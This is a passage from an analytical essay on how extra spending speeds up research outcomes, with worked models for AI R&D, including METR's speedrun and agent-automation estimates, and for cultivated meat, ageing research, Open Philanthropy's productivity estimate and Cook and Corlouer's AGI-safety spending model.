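Researchers measure progress in AI every few months, though the field has no single finishing date. The leading companies have multiplied their spending on AI research year after year. Unlike vaccines and fusion, AI systems can also do some of the research themselves.

### What the money buys

A company that wants faster progress can hire more staff, buy computing for experiments, buy computing to run AI models that do research, or pay for larger final training runs, which produce the models it releases. Each option has a different limit.

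Experienced staff are scarce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the workforces of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, at least half of a company's staff have been there for less than a year. Companies also compete for the same experts, so part of any extra money goes on higher pay, as Goolsbee found for American physicists and engineers.

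Experiments take most of the computing in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. A single company can outbid others for chips, but the industry as a whole can't install more than the factories make. World computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Data centres also need electricity and local consent. In the United States, local opposition ended at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

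The benefit of buying more computing power to run AI researchers is limited by what the models can do. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading company already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, provided that models reach expert level at today's running costs. Until then, people have to do the tasks at which the models fail, and running more copies of the models doesn't help with those.

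A final training run can take three months or more, and its results often shape the next one, so it imposes a fixed wait like that of a clinical trial. Companies can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, although Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go. Training also needs data, and the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers, but biology may depend on slower and more expensive experiments.

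### Growth in efficiency divided by growth in effort

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research, r, from two growth rates:

r = growth in algorithmic efficiency / growth in research effort.

If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, a company can match last year's model with a third of the computing. Research effort is spending adjusted for the prices of what the money buys. If a company raises its spending from €1 billion to €2.4 billion in a year while the prices of staff and computing fall by 20 per cent on average, the €2.4 billion buys what would have cost €3 billion the year before, so its research effort has tripled.

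Few companies publish such accounts, but one can also estimate the growth of effort by averaging the growth of each input, weighted by its share of spending. Because the yearly changes are so large, the calculation uses natural logarithms. Suppose staff grow 2.5-fold a year and make up a third of spending, and computing grows 3.3-fold and makes up the rest. Effort then grows by

1/3 × ln(2.5) + 2/3 × ln(3.3) = 1.10,

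which means that it triples each year. The result for r depends on which estimate of efficiency one uses.

| Yearly rise in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | First stage of training, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | First stage of training, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | First stage of training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages, newer estimate | 2.1 |

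The split between staff and computing matters much less, because both have grown at similar rates. With efficiency tripling, r is 0.94 if staff make up a tenth of spending and 1.04 if they make up half.

Spending on coding agents is newer and could change the answer more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If those agents averaged 5 per cent of research spending over that period, r would be about 0.7 instead of the 1.0 that Cunningham and colleagues estimate, unless efficiency had also grown faster in response. They left this spending out of their estimate because nobody outside the companies knows the true share.

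### Why r does not give the time saved

AI research could have an r of 1 without following the proportional rule. That value could come from a λ of 1 and a φ of 0, or from a value of 0.5 for both. With a constant budget, a gift worth a tenth of a year's spending would bring a result forward by 36.5 days in the first case and 18 days in the second.

Chan and colleagues use separate estimates of the two exponents, from an earlier study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Averaged across three areas of AI research, λ is 1.40 and r is about 1.4. With that λ, the same gift would save 51 days. But Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who published papers in each area, and those researchers were also using rapidly growing amounts of computing. Ho and Whitfill may therefore have attributed gains from computing to the researchers.

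The growth of other people's spending matters even more. Suppose real spending on AI research triples every year whatever happens, and the result is three years away. Yearly spending will then be 27 times today's level when the result arrives. A gift worth a tenth of today's yearly budget would bring the result forward by 1.4 days if λ is 1 and by 3.5 days if λ is 0.5. If spending grows only because earlier research succeeded, the gift would bring it forward by 36.5 and 18 days respectively. Christiano and Habryka's disagreement over ChatGPT was partly about the difference between these two cases, and knowing r would not have resolved it.

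### The price of a 1 per cent gain

In July 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated the cost of progress in the NanoGPT speedrun. This is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

METR interviewed two leading contestants about the time they had spent on six of their records. It also had an AI model estimate the hours spent on every record from the code and related discussion. The model's estimates were too low for the six records METR could check, so METR raised the estimates. It estimated that each 1 per cent cut in training time took about 16 hours of work, which would cost roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

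In the contest's first months, a 1 per cent gain cost only about $200, because contestants could borrow existing techniques. The cost then rose, but stayed roughly level while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half.

If the price of each 1 per cent cut is constant, reaching a given time costs a fixed sum, as the proportional rule assumes. Going from 90 seconds to 60 takes about 40 such cuts, or $100,000 of work, and $10,000 pays for a tenth of that whether it is spent first or last. The constant price also implies a φ of about 1 over this range, so a constant effort brings the same percentage gain each month. It cannot be used to estimate λ, however, because METR compared progress with total work, not with the number of people working at once. If twice as many contestants had entered in the same month, some of them might have made the same discoveries.

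METR also let AI agents try to beat a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds, with each agent spending up to $10,000 on models and chips. Two older models found nothing that survived retesting. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, cut the time by about 1.5 and 1 per cent respectively. METR then calculated the budget at which people would have done just as well, which ranged from zero to about $3,000 depending on the model. The agent is better value than people only below that budget.

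For the newer models, each doubling of the budget brought a roughly equal gain, while returns to human work in the same contest were close to proportional. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR explain such results by comparing an agent to an apple picker who can reach only the lower branches. The picker works fast at first, but once those branches are bare, a second picker of the same height adds nothing. A company could therefore be right to expect steady returns from hiring people and steeply falling returns from running more agents on the same problem.

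The break-even budgets depend heavily on the price of human work. The figure for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120 if people could make a 1 per cent gain for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if the same gain cost them $10,000. Newer models would probably do better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that public models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

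### Do experiments limit the gain from more researchers?

The two contestants METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and one said the bottleneck had been ideas. In the agents' attempts, by contrast, experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the spending. Experiments on the largest models cost far more than those on NanoGPT, so if a company had many more researchers, most of them might be waiting for chips.

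How much a lack of computing matters depends on whether researchers can make up for it, perhaps by designing better experiments. Suppose staff account for a third of research costs, and AI models multiply the number of researchers while computing for experiments stays the same. The table shows the factor by which research effort would rise.

| Researchers multiplied by | No substitution | Partial substitution | Perfect substitution |
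|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.6 | 34 |

In the first column, each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing, and extra researchers without it have nothing to do. In the second, effort rises with the cube root of the number of researchers. In the third, researchers can replace experiments entirely.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which column is closest to the truth in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). They studied how AI companies responded when the relative prices of staff and computing changed. If a company buys much more computing when it becomes cheaper relative to staff, the two can probably replace each other. Their estimates ranged from easy substitution to no substitution, depending on what they assumed about experiments. They found no substitution when they assumed that useful experiments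 have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

Researchers disagree about whether AI experiments have to keep up with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues note that small experiments may reveal little about what works at much larger scales. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when there is a lot of computing but only small ones when there is little. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and more research might improve those predictions. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing needed for experiments, but they reduce it in the same proportion for the largest training runs. If experiments have to keep up with those runs, better algorithms alone will leave computing just as scarce.

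The dispute matters less than it appears to when deciding what extra money would achieve, because money can buy researchers and chips together, and doubling both doubles research effort in all three columns. A shortage of experiments therefore limits the gains from better AI researchers using existing chips more than it limits the gains from a larger budget. The exception is when chips are unavailable at any reasonable price, as might happen if every company expanded at once.

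Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment that gives teams random amounts of labour and computing. It would be cheaper for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both doubled. The last answer would be the most useful to a funder because it gives λ directly. If managers expected 1.7 times the progress from doubling both, λ would be about 0.77.

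Some work may have to happen in sequence, even at a company with plenty of chips and staff. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* extends the usual model of AI progress with a limit on how much research can run in parallel. With such a limit, λ falls as research effort grows, so an estimate of λ from today's companies could be much too high for a company with millions of AI researchers.

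### When AI improves AI research

Better AI can speed up the research that produces the next AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that if AI automated this research completely, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues turned the idea into a condition that applies before full automation. Progress keeps accelerating, with no growth in staff or computing, if

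r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Across past models, each additional point has been associated with roughly 15 per cent more training computation, and they assume that 15 per cent more efficient algorithms would have the same effect. If r is 1, making algorithms 15 per cent more efficient takes 15 per cent more research effort. So if a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by at least 15 per cent, that increase is enough to produce the next one-point improvement.

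They estimated the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI had made no difference to engineers' productivity at the start and had quadrupled it by the end, as staff at Anthropic reported in a survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold.

Both the threshold and the 9 per cent estimate could be wrong. The threshold is 1/(6.5 × r), so if efficiency is rising tenfold a year and r is 2.1, it falls to about 7 per cent, which is below the estimate. But Cunningham and colleagues think that the staff exaggerated their gains, and a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises total research effort less than fourfold, because experiments also matter. If staff account for a third of effort and can only partly substitute for experiments, the estimate drops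 to about 3 per cent. The average may also hide a recent rise, since an extra point from a model that can do research is probably worth more than one from a model that could hardly write code.

Feedback makes money more productive even below the threshold. At 9 per cent per point and an r of 1, each gain in efficiency leads to another that is 0.56 times as large, which leads to a third, and so on. A permanent 1 per cent rise in staff and computing would then eventually raise efficiency by

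1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … ≈ 2.3 per cent.

Returns are more than proportional in the sense that 1 per cent more effort eventually improves the technology by more than 1 per cent. Above the threshold, the series has no finite sum, and the gain keeps growing as long as the condition holds.

The same feedback does not increase the number of days a gift saves, for the same reason φ dropped out of the calculation earlier. With a constant budget and a λ of 1, a gift of a tenth of a year's spending brings each better model, and the help that model gives, 36.5 days sooner, whether feedback is strong or absent. But if feedback eventually makes progress ten times as fast, a 36.5-day lead will then represent as much progress as a one-year lead does now. Feedback of this kind therefore matters to a company racing another, but not to a funder who wants a particular result sooner.

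Feedback can also work through money. When better models bring in more revenue or investment, companies can buy more chips and staff, so the gift also brings later funding forward. In a field whose spending triples every year, this effect accounts for the difference between bringing a result forward by 36.5 days and by 1.4 days. Cunningham and colleagues include these economic feedback loops in their model but not in the 15 per cent threshold. They note that AI companies still depend heavily on outside investors, so budgets depend on investors' expectations as well as on what the models can do.

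### Efficiency and capability

Two papers from autumn 2026 analyse what would happen if AI did most or all of AI research while the amount of computing power stayed fixed. Chan and colleagues assume full automation, under which progress accelerates if r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across the three areas of AI research, although the uncertainty ranges for two of them include values below 1. At the average values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

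This forecast also depends on λ, which cannot be worked out from r alone. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed the same, each doubling would take 91 per cent as long as the last, and a tenfold acceleration would take about 44 months. Chan and colleagues also left out shortages of computing and data, and they warn that the equation may not hold for so much research labour.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, from its efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing. He objects to the usual model, which treats AI researchers as a single quantity and so implies that enough first-year students could replace the best researcher in the field. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. Improving capability alone spreads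 the same computing over more tasks, leaving less for each. Lasting acceleration requires both to improve fast enough.

He estimates the return on capability at 3.45 and the return on efficiency at 1.07. Both have to exceed 1. When he varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, both exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are so uncertain. The return on efficiency was lower than the return on capability in 80 per cent of simulations, and uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving contributed more to the result than all the other inputs together.

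Tadepalli held computing fixed, but a funder can buy more of it, and in his model doubling computing has the same effect as doubling efficiency. Money can therefore make up for slow progress in efficiency, at least for a time, but not for slow progress in capability. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks, and a company has enough computing to supply as much AI labour as it has human labour. Under his central assumption about how far tasks can replace each other, the company does twice as much research as its staff would alone. With ten times the computing it does 4.3 times as much, and no amount of computing raises that above 5.9 times. An AI that could do more of the tasks would raise this limit.

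### What METR and the companies reported

The clearest sign of a faster pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over 11 weeks at the company. They estimated that its models' scores on a version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, which, taken literally, means the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

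That remainder does not measure what extra money achieved, because Anthropic's spending was already growing in the earlier period and a good idea could also have raised the pace. Outsiders cannot check the split because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors.

The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is evidence against a current bottleneck, but one could still appear later. In the table of researchers and experiments, for example, partial and perfect substitution give almost the same result when the number of researchers doubles, but their results differ more than sevenfold when it rises a hundredfold.

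Anthropic also reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that this doesn't necessarily mean they are doing eight times as much research. If code takes little effort to write, engineers can test many more ideas without finding good ones any more often. A reader of his post pointed out that if coding had taken half their time, and every piece of code still needed the same amount of other work, they could at most have doubled their output. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that they now write code for things that were not worth coding before, which probably add less to progress.

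OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October AI agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. But agents failed three-quarters of the time at writing the complex code that runs OpenAI's models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). More money for agents would therefore speed up some parts of the work far more than others.

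The agents are also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that some used up to $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000, twice the salary that METR assumed for a junior AI researcher, although OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models. Some of the apparent effect of better tools therefore comes from a larger budget. Anyone who counts the extra progress but leaves the agents' computing out of research effort will overestimate r.

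Extra money may also be having an effect even when progress doesn't speed up. On the ECI, tripling training compute adds about seven points, whatever the starting score. A company therefore has to keep multiplying its compute or its efficiency for its score to rise at a constant rate. With a level budget, the score would probably rise more slowly.

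## How the choice of formula changes published estimates

The table applies the formulas from earlier sections to the standard case, in which a field spends €100 million a year and is ten years from its goal. It compares the usual gift of €10 million with one of €900 million, which would multiply the first year's budget by ten. The field would start spending either gift at once and use it up within a year.

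| Formula | Days saved by €10 million | Years saved by €900 million |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule | 36.5 | 9.0 |
| Four of the ten years fixed | 36.5 | 5.4 |
| Budget grows 20% a year because of progress | 36 | 4.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 18 | 2.2 |
| λ = 0.2 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Budget grows 20% a year by the calendar | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| The same growth with λ = 0.5 | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| Gift to a step off the critical path | 0 | 0 |

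Several formulas give the same estimate for the €10 million gift but different estimates for the €900 million gift. Including four fixed years doesn't change the time saved by the smaller gift, but it reduces the time saved by the larger one by 3.6 years and leaves €360 million of it unspent. A λ of 0.5 halves the time saved by the smaller gift and cuts the time saved by the larger one to a quarter. When the budget grows with calendar time, diminishing returns increase the effect of the smaller gift but reduce that of the larger one.

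The pace of spending also affects how early a field finishes. At λ = 0.5, a field that spent the large gift at €90 million a year would finish 2.7 years early instead of 2.2, and would need only €653 million of the gift.

### The Good Food Institute

After Bruers published his estimate for cell-based meat, a reader who posts as shaybenmoshe shared a model of GFI's effect on the climate, made without GFI's involvement. The model uses Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool in which each input can be a range instead of a single number. As Bruers summarised it, $200 million brings the meat forward by 0.7 years, and the meat has a 25 per cent chance of halving yearly emissions of 7.8 billion tonnes.

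Those central figures give an average of 975 million tonnes a year, or 683 million tonnes over 0.7 years, at $0.29 a tonne. The model's result was $1.40 a tonne, with a 90 per cent range from $0.05 to $5.42. Bruers attributed the model's higher estimate to the wide ranges of the inputs.

The estimate of 0.7 years applies only to a sum of $200 million. Using it to value a single dollar means applying the proportional rule to a field that spends $286 million a year. Bruers had assumed an annual budget of about $100 million, for which the rule would give two years. Diminishing returns could explain the difference. If the field spent the extra $200 million in one year, its budget would triple, and with a λ of 0.5 it would save 0.73 years.

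If the 0.7 years came from the proportional rule instead, other formulas would change the result:

- With λ = 0.5 and the money spent in one year, the saving falls to 0.3 years and the cost rises to $0.68 a tonne.
- If other funders' budgets grow by 20 per cent a year for ten years whatever happens, the saving falls to 35 days and the cost rises to $2.10 a tonne.

Both results are well inside the model's own range, whose upper end is over 100 times its lower end.

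A dollar given to GFI may also bring in more than a dollar of research. Giving Green's *Good Food Institute* reports that GFI's partnership with the Bezos Earth Fund led to $100 million for three research centres. If that money would otherwise have gone to something unrelated, it belongs in x, and the time saved per dollar of GFI's own budget could be several times higher.

### Ageing research

Sarah Constantin, who ran a non-profit that tests anti-ageing treatments, estimated the value of such research in Hourglass Magazine's *Cost-Effectiveness of Aging Research* (2018). She measured benefits in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which are years of healthy life lost to illness or early death. She assumed a successful treatment would delay age-related disease by ten years from the age of 50, so that a 70-year-old would have the health risks of a 60-year-old. That would prevent about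 177 million DALYs a year worldwide.

She used Cotton-Barratt's formula for problems of unknown difficulty, with an average value of 0.56 for p/ln(y/z), the term that combines the chance of success with the likely wait. Annual spending on ageing research itself was $1.8 billion to $4.5 billion, which gave a cost of $42 per DALY. Including research on cancer, Alzheimer's and other age-related diseases raised annual spending to about $104 billion and the cost to $1,050 per DALY.

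The proportional rule leaves out the logarithm. If success were certain, it would give $24 and $588. With a λ of 0.5, those figures double to $47 and $1,176, close to Constantin's own. Her choice of formula therefore changes the answer by less than a factor of two, compared with a factor of 25 for her choice of which research to count.

That second choice is hard to settle. One reader objected that plans to defeat ageing also depend on cancer research, stem cells and genetic engineering. Constantin agreed that outside advances made such projections less reliable. But she added that specialists in ageing had made the field's most striking recent discovery, drugs that clear away worn-out cells, and that most cancer treatments do nothing to slow ageing.

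She compared her results with malaria nets, which she put at $437.50 per DALY. But her own figures for the nets, $1,965 for about eight DALYs, work out to $246 per DALY. At that price, the nets are more cost-effective once about a fifth of the other disease research counts as ageing research.

The ten-year delay was her own benchmark for what seemed achievable. She conceded that if the same money bought only a one-year delay, global poverty would probably be the better cause. If a one-year delay brings a tenth of the benefit, her lower figure rises from $42 to $420.

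Another reader guessed that a ten-year delay would cost a trillion dollars, and calculated that this was only $10 per year of life if ten billion people each gained ten years. That is an average cost, relevant to someone paying for the whole programme. At the current spending rate of about $4 billion a year, the programme would take some 240 years. A donor who discounts future benefits by 1 per cent a year would value benefits that far away at 9 per cent of their full amount, which would raise the proportional rule's $24 per DALY to about $260.

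Emanuele Ascani valued the research by a different goal, longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. In a reply to Constantin, he estimated that reaching it one year sooner would save 36.5 million lives, each worth 1,000 years in good health. That estimate doesn't include the cost of reaching it sooner. If the proportional rule applied to Constantin's narrow spending figures and success were certain, each healthy year would cost between 5 and 12 cents. Calendar growth of 20 per cent a year for ten years would raise that to between 36 and 91 cents. But Ascani's benefit from one year's advance is about 200 times Constantin's, so the assumed goal of the research affects the cost per healthy year far more than the choice of formula does.

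Ascani's later advice departs from the proportional rule. *How to evaluate neglectedness and tractability of aging research* (Ascani, 2019) recommends looking for problems that researchers must solve to reach the goal but will otherwise solve late, because speeding those up moves the date most. In effect, donors who follow this advice fund the critical path, and the F they divide by should be spending on that one problem. It is hard to know decades ahead which problem will be last.

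A more recent paper, which its author shared in *Should Effective Altruists Fund Aging Research?*, assumes, according to a commenter, that $5,500 could bring the reversal of ageing forward by one second, or $174 billion by one year. The commenter also gave a rough estimate from Google's Gemini that the field receives $11 billion a year. At that budget, the proportional rule gives about $350 a second, so the paper's assumption is 16 times more cautious. Diminishing returns alone would justify it if λ were 0.06. Calendar growth of 20 per cent a year would also justify it if the goal were 14 years away.

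### Open Philanthropy's estimate

The estimates so far concern when a result arrives. In *Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, Davidson (2022) instead estimated how much extra research would raise people's incomes. His unit of value, 1X, is the benefit of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He estimated that a dollar spent on research is worth 45X. By comparison, a dollar given to someone who lives on $500 a year is worth 100X, and Open Philanthropy's bar for grants in global health and wellbeing was then about 1,000X.

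Davidson used Jones's equation with a λ of 0.75 and a φ of −1.4. He considered any λ between 0.4 and 1 possible, but the choice affects an estimate of benefits less than an estimate of when a result will arrive. A different λ requires a different φ to fit the same data, so a lower λ makes the first year's gain in productivity smaller but slower to fade. In a simplified version of his model, with a constant number of researchers and benefits counted for 500 years, a λ of 1 raises the total by 11 per cent and a λ of 0.4 lowers it by 22 per cent. These changes would turn the 45X into 50X and 35X respectively.

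Davidson's warning about marginal returns could matter more. He notes that an extra dollar may achieve less than he assumed if the ablest people already work in research and the best projects already have money. If it bought only half as much effective research as he assumed, the result would halve, to about 22X.

For the year 1800, Davidson dropped his assumption that extra research leaves later research unchanged, and assumed instead that progress determined how much research followed. He put the number of researchers at about a million, so under the proportional rule one more researcher for a year would have brought modern technology forward by a millionth of a year. After deductions, including one for duplicated work, he estimated that a year of research in 1800 was about 100 times as valuable as one today. He attributes part of that gap to the difference in assumptions.

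In another scenario, research leads to a technology that allows growth to continue without a constantly increasing number of researchers. Davidson calculated that spending an extra 1 per cent of world income on research for a year would bring the technology forward by half a year, but by only a quarter of a year if research effort had doubled by the time it arrived. This matches x/F(T), the formula for budgets that grow with calendar time.

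His alternative scenarios multiply the main result by 0.4 to about 7, giving a range of 18X to 315X. He left out scenarios in which research suddenly accelerates growth, which could raise the figure far more, and possible harms, which could make it negative.

Errors in other inputs could be as large. Davidson credited formal research with only 40 per cent of productivity growth. Crediting research with all of that growth would raise the result to about 112X. His inputs imply that a dollar of research raises yearly output by 13 cents, while most studies of firms and industries find 30 cents to $1.30. He thought those studies might overestimate the return, partly because many assume that old research quickly loses its value.

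### Cook and Corlouer's model

The calculations above ask what a given sum achieves. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, asked how fast funders should spend the money they have. They imagined a single funder who wants AGI to go well and does not know when it will arrive. The funder can pay for safety research, pay for influence over AI developers, or save. Their equation for money M is

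change in M per year = rM − x_R − x_I,

where r is the rate at which savings grow and the last two terms are yearly spending on research and influence. The stock of research, R, follows

change in R per year = x_R^η × R^α − δR.

The exponent η corresponds to λ. Cook and Corlouer set it at 0.3 for research, so doubling the money makes research grow 1.23 times as fast, and at 0.2 for influence. The exponent α corresponds to φ, and they set it at zero for research, so existing work makes new work neither easier nor harder. The last term reduces the value of old research by 3 per cent a year. Influence follows a similar equation, but it loses value faster and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

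Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, S:

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here γ is the weight given to research, and ρ determines how easily research can make up for a lack of influence. If AGI arrives at a given moment, the chance of success is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

This is an S-shaped curve, in which S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50 per cent chance of success and l sets the curve's steepness. The funder chooses the spending plan with the highest average chance of success over all possible arrival dates, after a discount of 2 per cent a year for other catastrophes. In this model, research has value only if it is ready in time, and finishing it earlier adds nothing.

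Diminishing returns determine how much research a funder loses by spending quickly. With η at 0.3, $10 million a year for ten years produces five times as much research as $100 million in one year, if we ignore the loss of old work. Under the proportional rule, η is 1 and the two plans produce the same amount. The best plan could then alternate between spending nothing and spending everything.

Cook and Corlouer tried weaker diminishing returns (0.45 for research and 0.3 for influence) and stronger ones (0.15 and 0.1). The funder should spend faster when diminishing returns are weaker. The recommended rate also depended on when AGI was likely to arrive and how hard it was to make safe. The table gives the approximate share of capital that the funder should spend each year up to 2030.

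| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is close, but more slowly if it is further off. A funder who starts on the flat lower part of the success curve may do best to save until they have enough money to reach the steep part.

In the model, raising the initial $4 billion by a tenth increases the funder's objective, the discounted chance of success, by 1.5 percentage points. Each tenth of the existing money adds about 2.9 points on average, so the next dollar achieves about half as much as the average one. Multiplying the funding by ten only doubles the discounted chance of success.

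These figures rest on about 40 inputs. Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each estimate, "sometimes no more". One of them, the $4 billion, was soon out of date. It was a share of $32.3 billion in total funds, of which $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the following month. Halving the starting money cuts the objective by 31 per cent.

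When Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at once, the best constant rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year, still above the community's actual rate, which he and Corlouer had put at 3 per cent at most. However, the model largely leaves out research that other people would do anyway, which Cook and Corlouer call probably its biggest weakness. They suggest that a very different model could treat a funder's money as speeding up progress that was already coming, as the proportional rule does.

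### Can the formula reverse a ranking?

If every field had the same λ and a budget that stayed constant over time, changing λ would multiply the value of every small research gift by the same number, without changing their ranking. The ranking can change when the fields differ. Suppose one field spends €20 million a year with a λ of 0.2, another spends €50 million a year with a λ of 0.75, and their goals are equally valuable. The proportional rule favours the smaller field by 2.5 to 1, but accounting for diminishing returns favours the larger one by 1.5 to 1.

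Rankings are less stable when a donor compares research with something else, because the choice of formula changes only the research estimate. Bruers put cell-based meat at 100 animals per euro and the best animal charities at ten. The formulas in the first table would cut the 100 to 50 with λ = 0.5, to 20 with λ = 0.2, and to about 14 with calendar growth, so research stays ahead in each case. It falls behind if calendar growth raises other funders' budgets more than tenfold before the goal is reached, or if the gift pays for a step that isn't delaying the result.

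The ranking also depended on the choice of F. Bruers's method gives about eight animals per dollar, below the charities, when F is cultivated meat companies' funding in 2021, and 135 when F is their much lower funding in 2025.

At 45X, research is worth less than cash for the very poor, at 100X. Several of Davidson's alternative scenarios would reverse that order, but even the highest figure in his range, 315X, is less than a third of Open Philanthropy's bar for grants.

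A donor's own size can reverse a ranking too. ABlank's comparison of U/F, the yearly benefit per euro of yearly funding, holds only for a donor too small to change which project finishes first. In the comments on Bruers's post, ABlank worked out that a larger donor should favour the higher

(U − K × F) / C,

where C is the project's total cost and K is the good that a euro does elsewhere. The term K × F appears because finishing a year sooner means paying F that other people would have paid. For example, project A yields 1,000 units a year, costs €1 billion and receives €100 million a year. Project B yields 600 units, costs €2 billion and receives €50 million. Money spent elsewhere yields two units per €1 million. A donor with €1 million a year should support B, which scores 12 units per €1 million of yearly funding against A's ten. A donor with €200 million a year should pay for A first,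 because it scores 0.8 on the second measure and B only 0.25.

The usual preference for neglected causes can also be wrong, because it assumes diminishing returns, as Donny Feng explains. Returns increase on the lower part of an S-shaped curve like Cook and Corlouer's. There, the next euro may do more for the better-funded of two causes, because the other is still too far from having a real chance of success.

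### Is the simple rule accurate enough?

For a small gift, someone could reasonably accept the proportional rule's error, because other inputs are often more uncertain than the formula.

| Choice | How much it changes the estimate |
|---|---|
| A 10% or 25% chance of success for cell-based meat | 2.5-fold |
| λ of 0.2 or 1 | 5-fold |
| Level budget, or 20% calendar growth for ten years | 7-fold |
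| Ageing research alone, or all research on age-related disease | 25-fold |
| Ten-year delay of disease, or longevity escape velocity | 200-fold |

The chance of success looks minor in the table only because Bruers and shaybenmoshe guessed similar values. In *Cultured meat*, Linch describes going from optimism to broad pessimism after reading studies of production costs, while a colleague who had examined the same studies preferred to stay more agnostic. Lowering the chance of success from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would change an estimate more than any correction to λ in the table.

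Independent uncertainties also combine to less than their product. If the other inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and the formula independently by a factor of five, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 17 rather than 50. Better data on the chance of success would then help a donor more than a better formula.

But this argument depends on the formula being as likely to underestimate as to overestimate. In the first table, no alternative shows a small gift saving more time than the proportional rule does. Crowding in, or a gift aimed at the critical path, can save more, but diminishing returns and calendar growth are common enough that an uncorrected estimate will more often be too high. This bias matters when research is compared with something like malaria nets, whose estimated value doesn't depend on how research responds to money. A donor who uses the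 rule to compare many research projects and picks the one with the highest figure will also tend to pick one whose estimate is far too high.

The defence is weaker still for large gifts, because at λ = 0.2 the proportional rule overstates the effect of €10 million by a factor of five and that of €900 million by a factor of 15. The rule also cannot help a donor decide when to give, as Cook and Corlouer's funder was doing, because it assigns the same value to early and late gifts.
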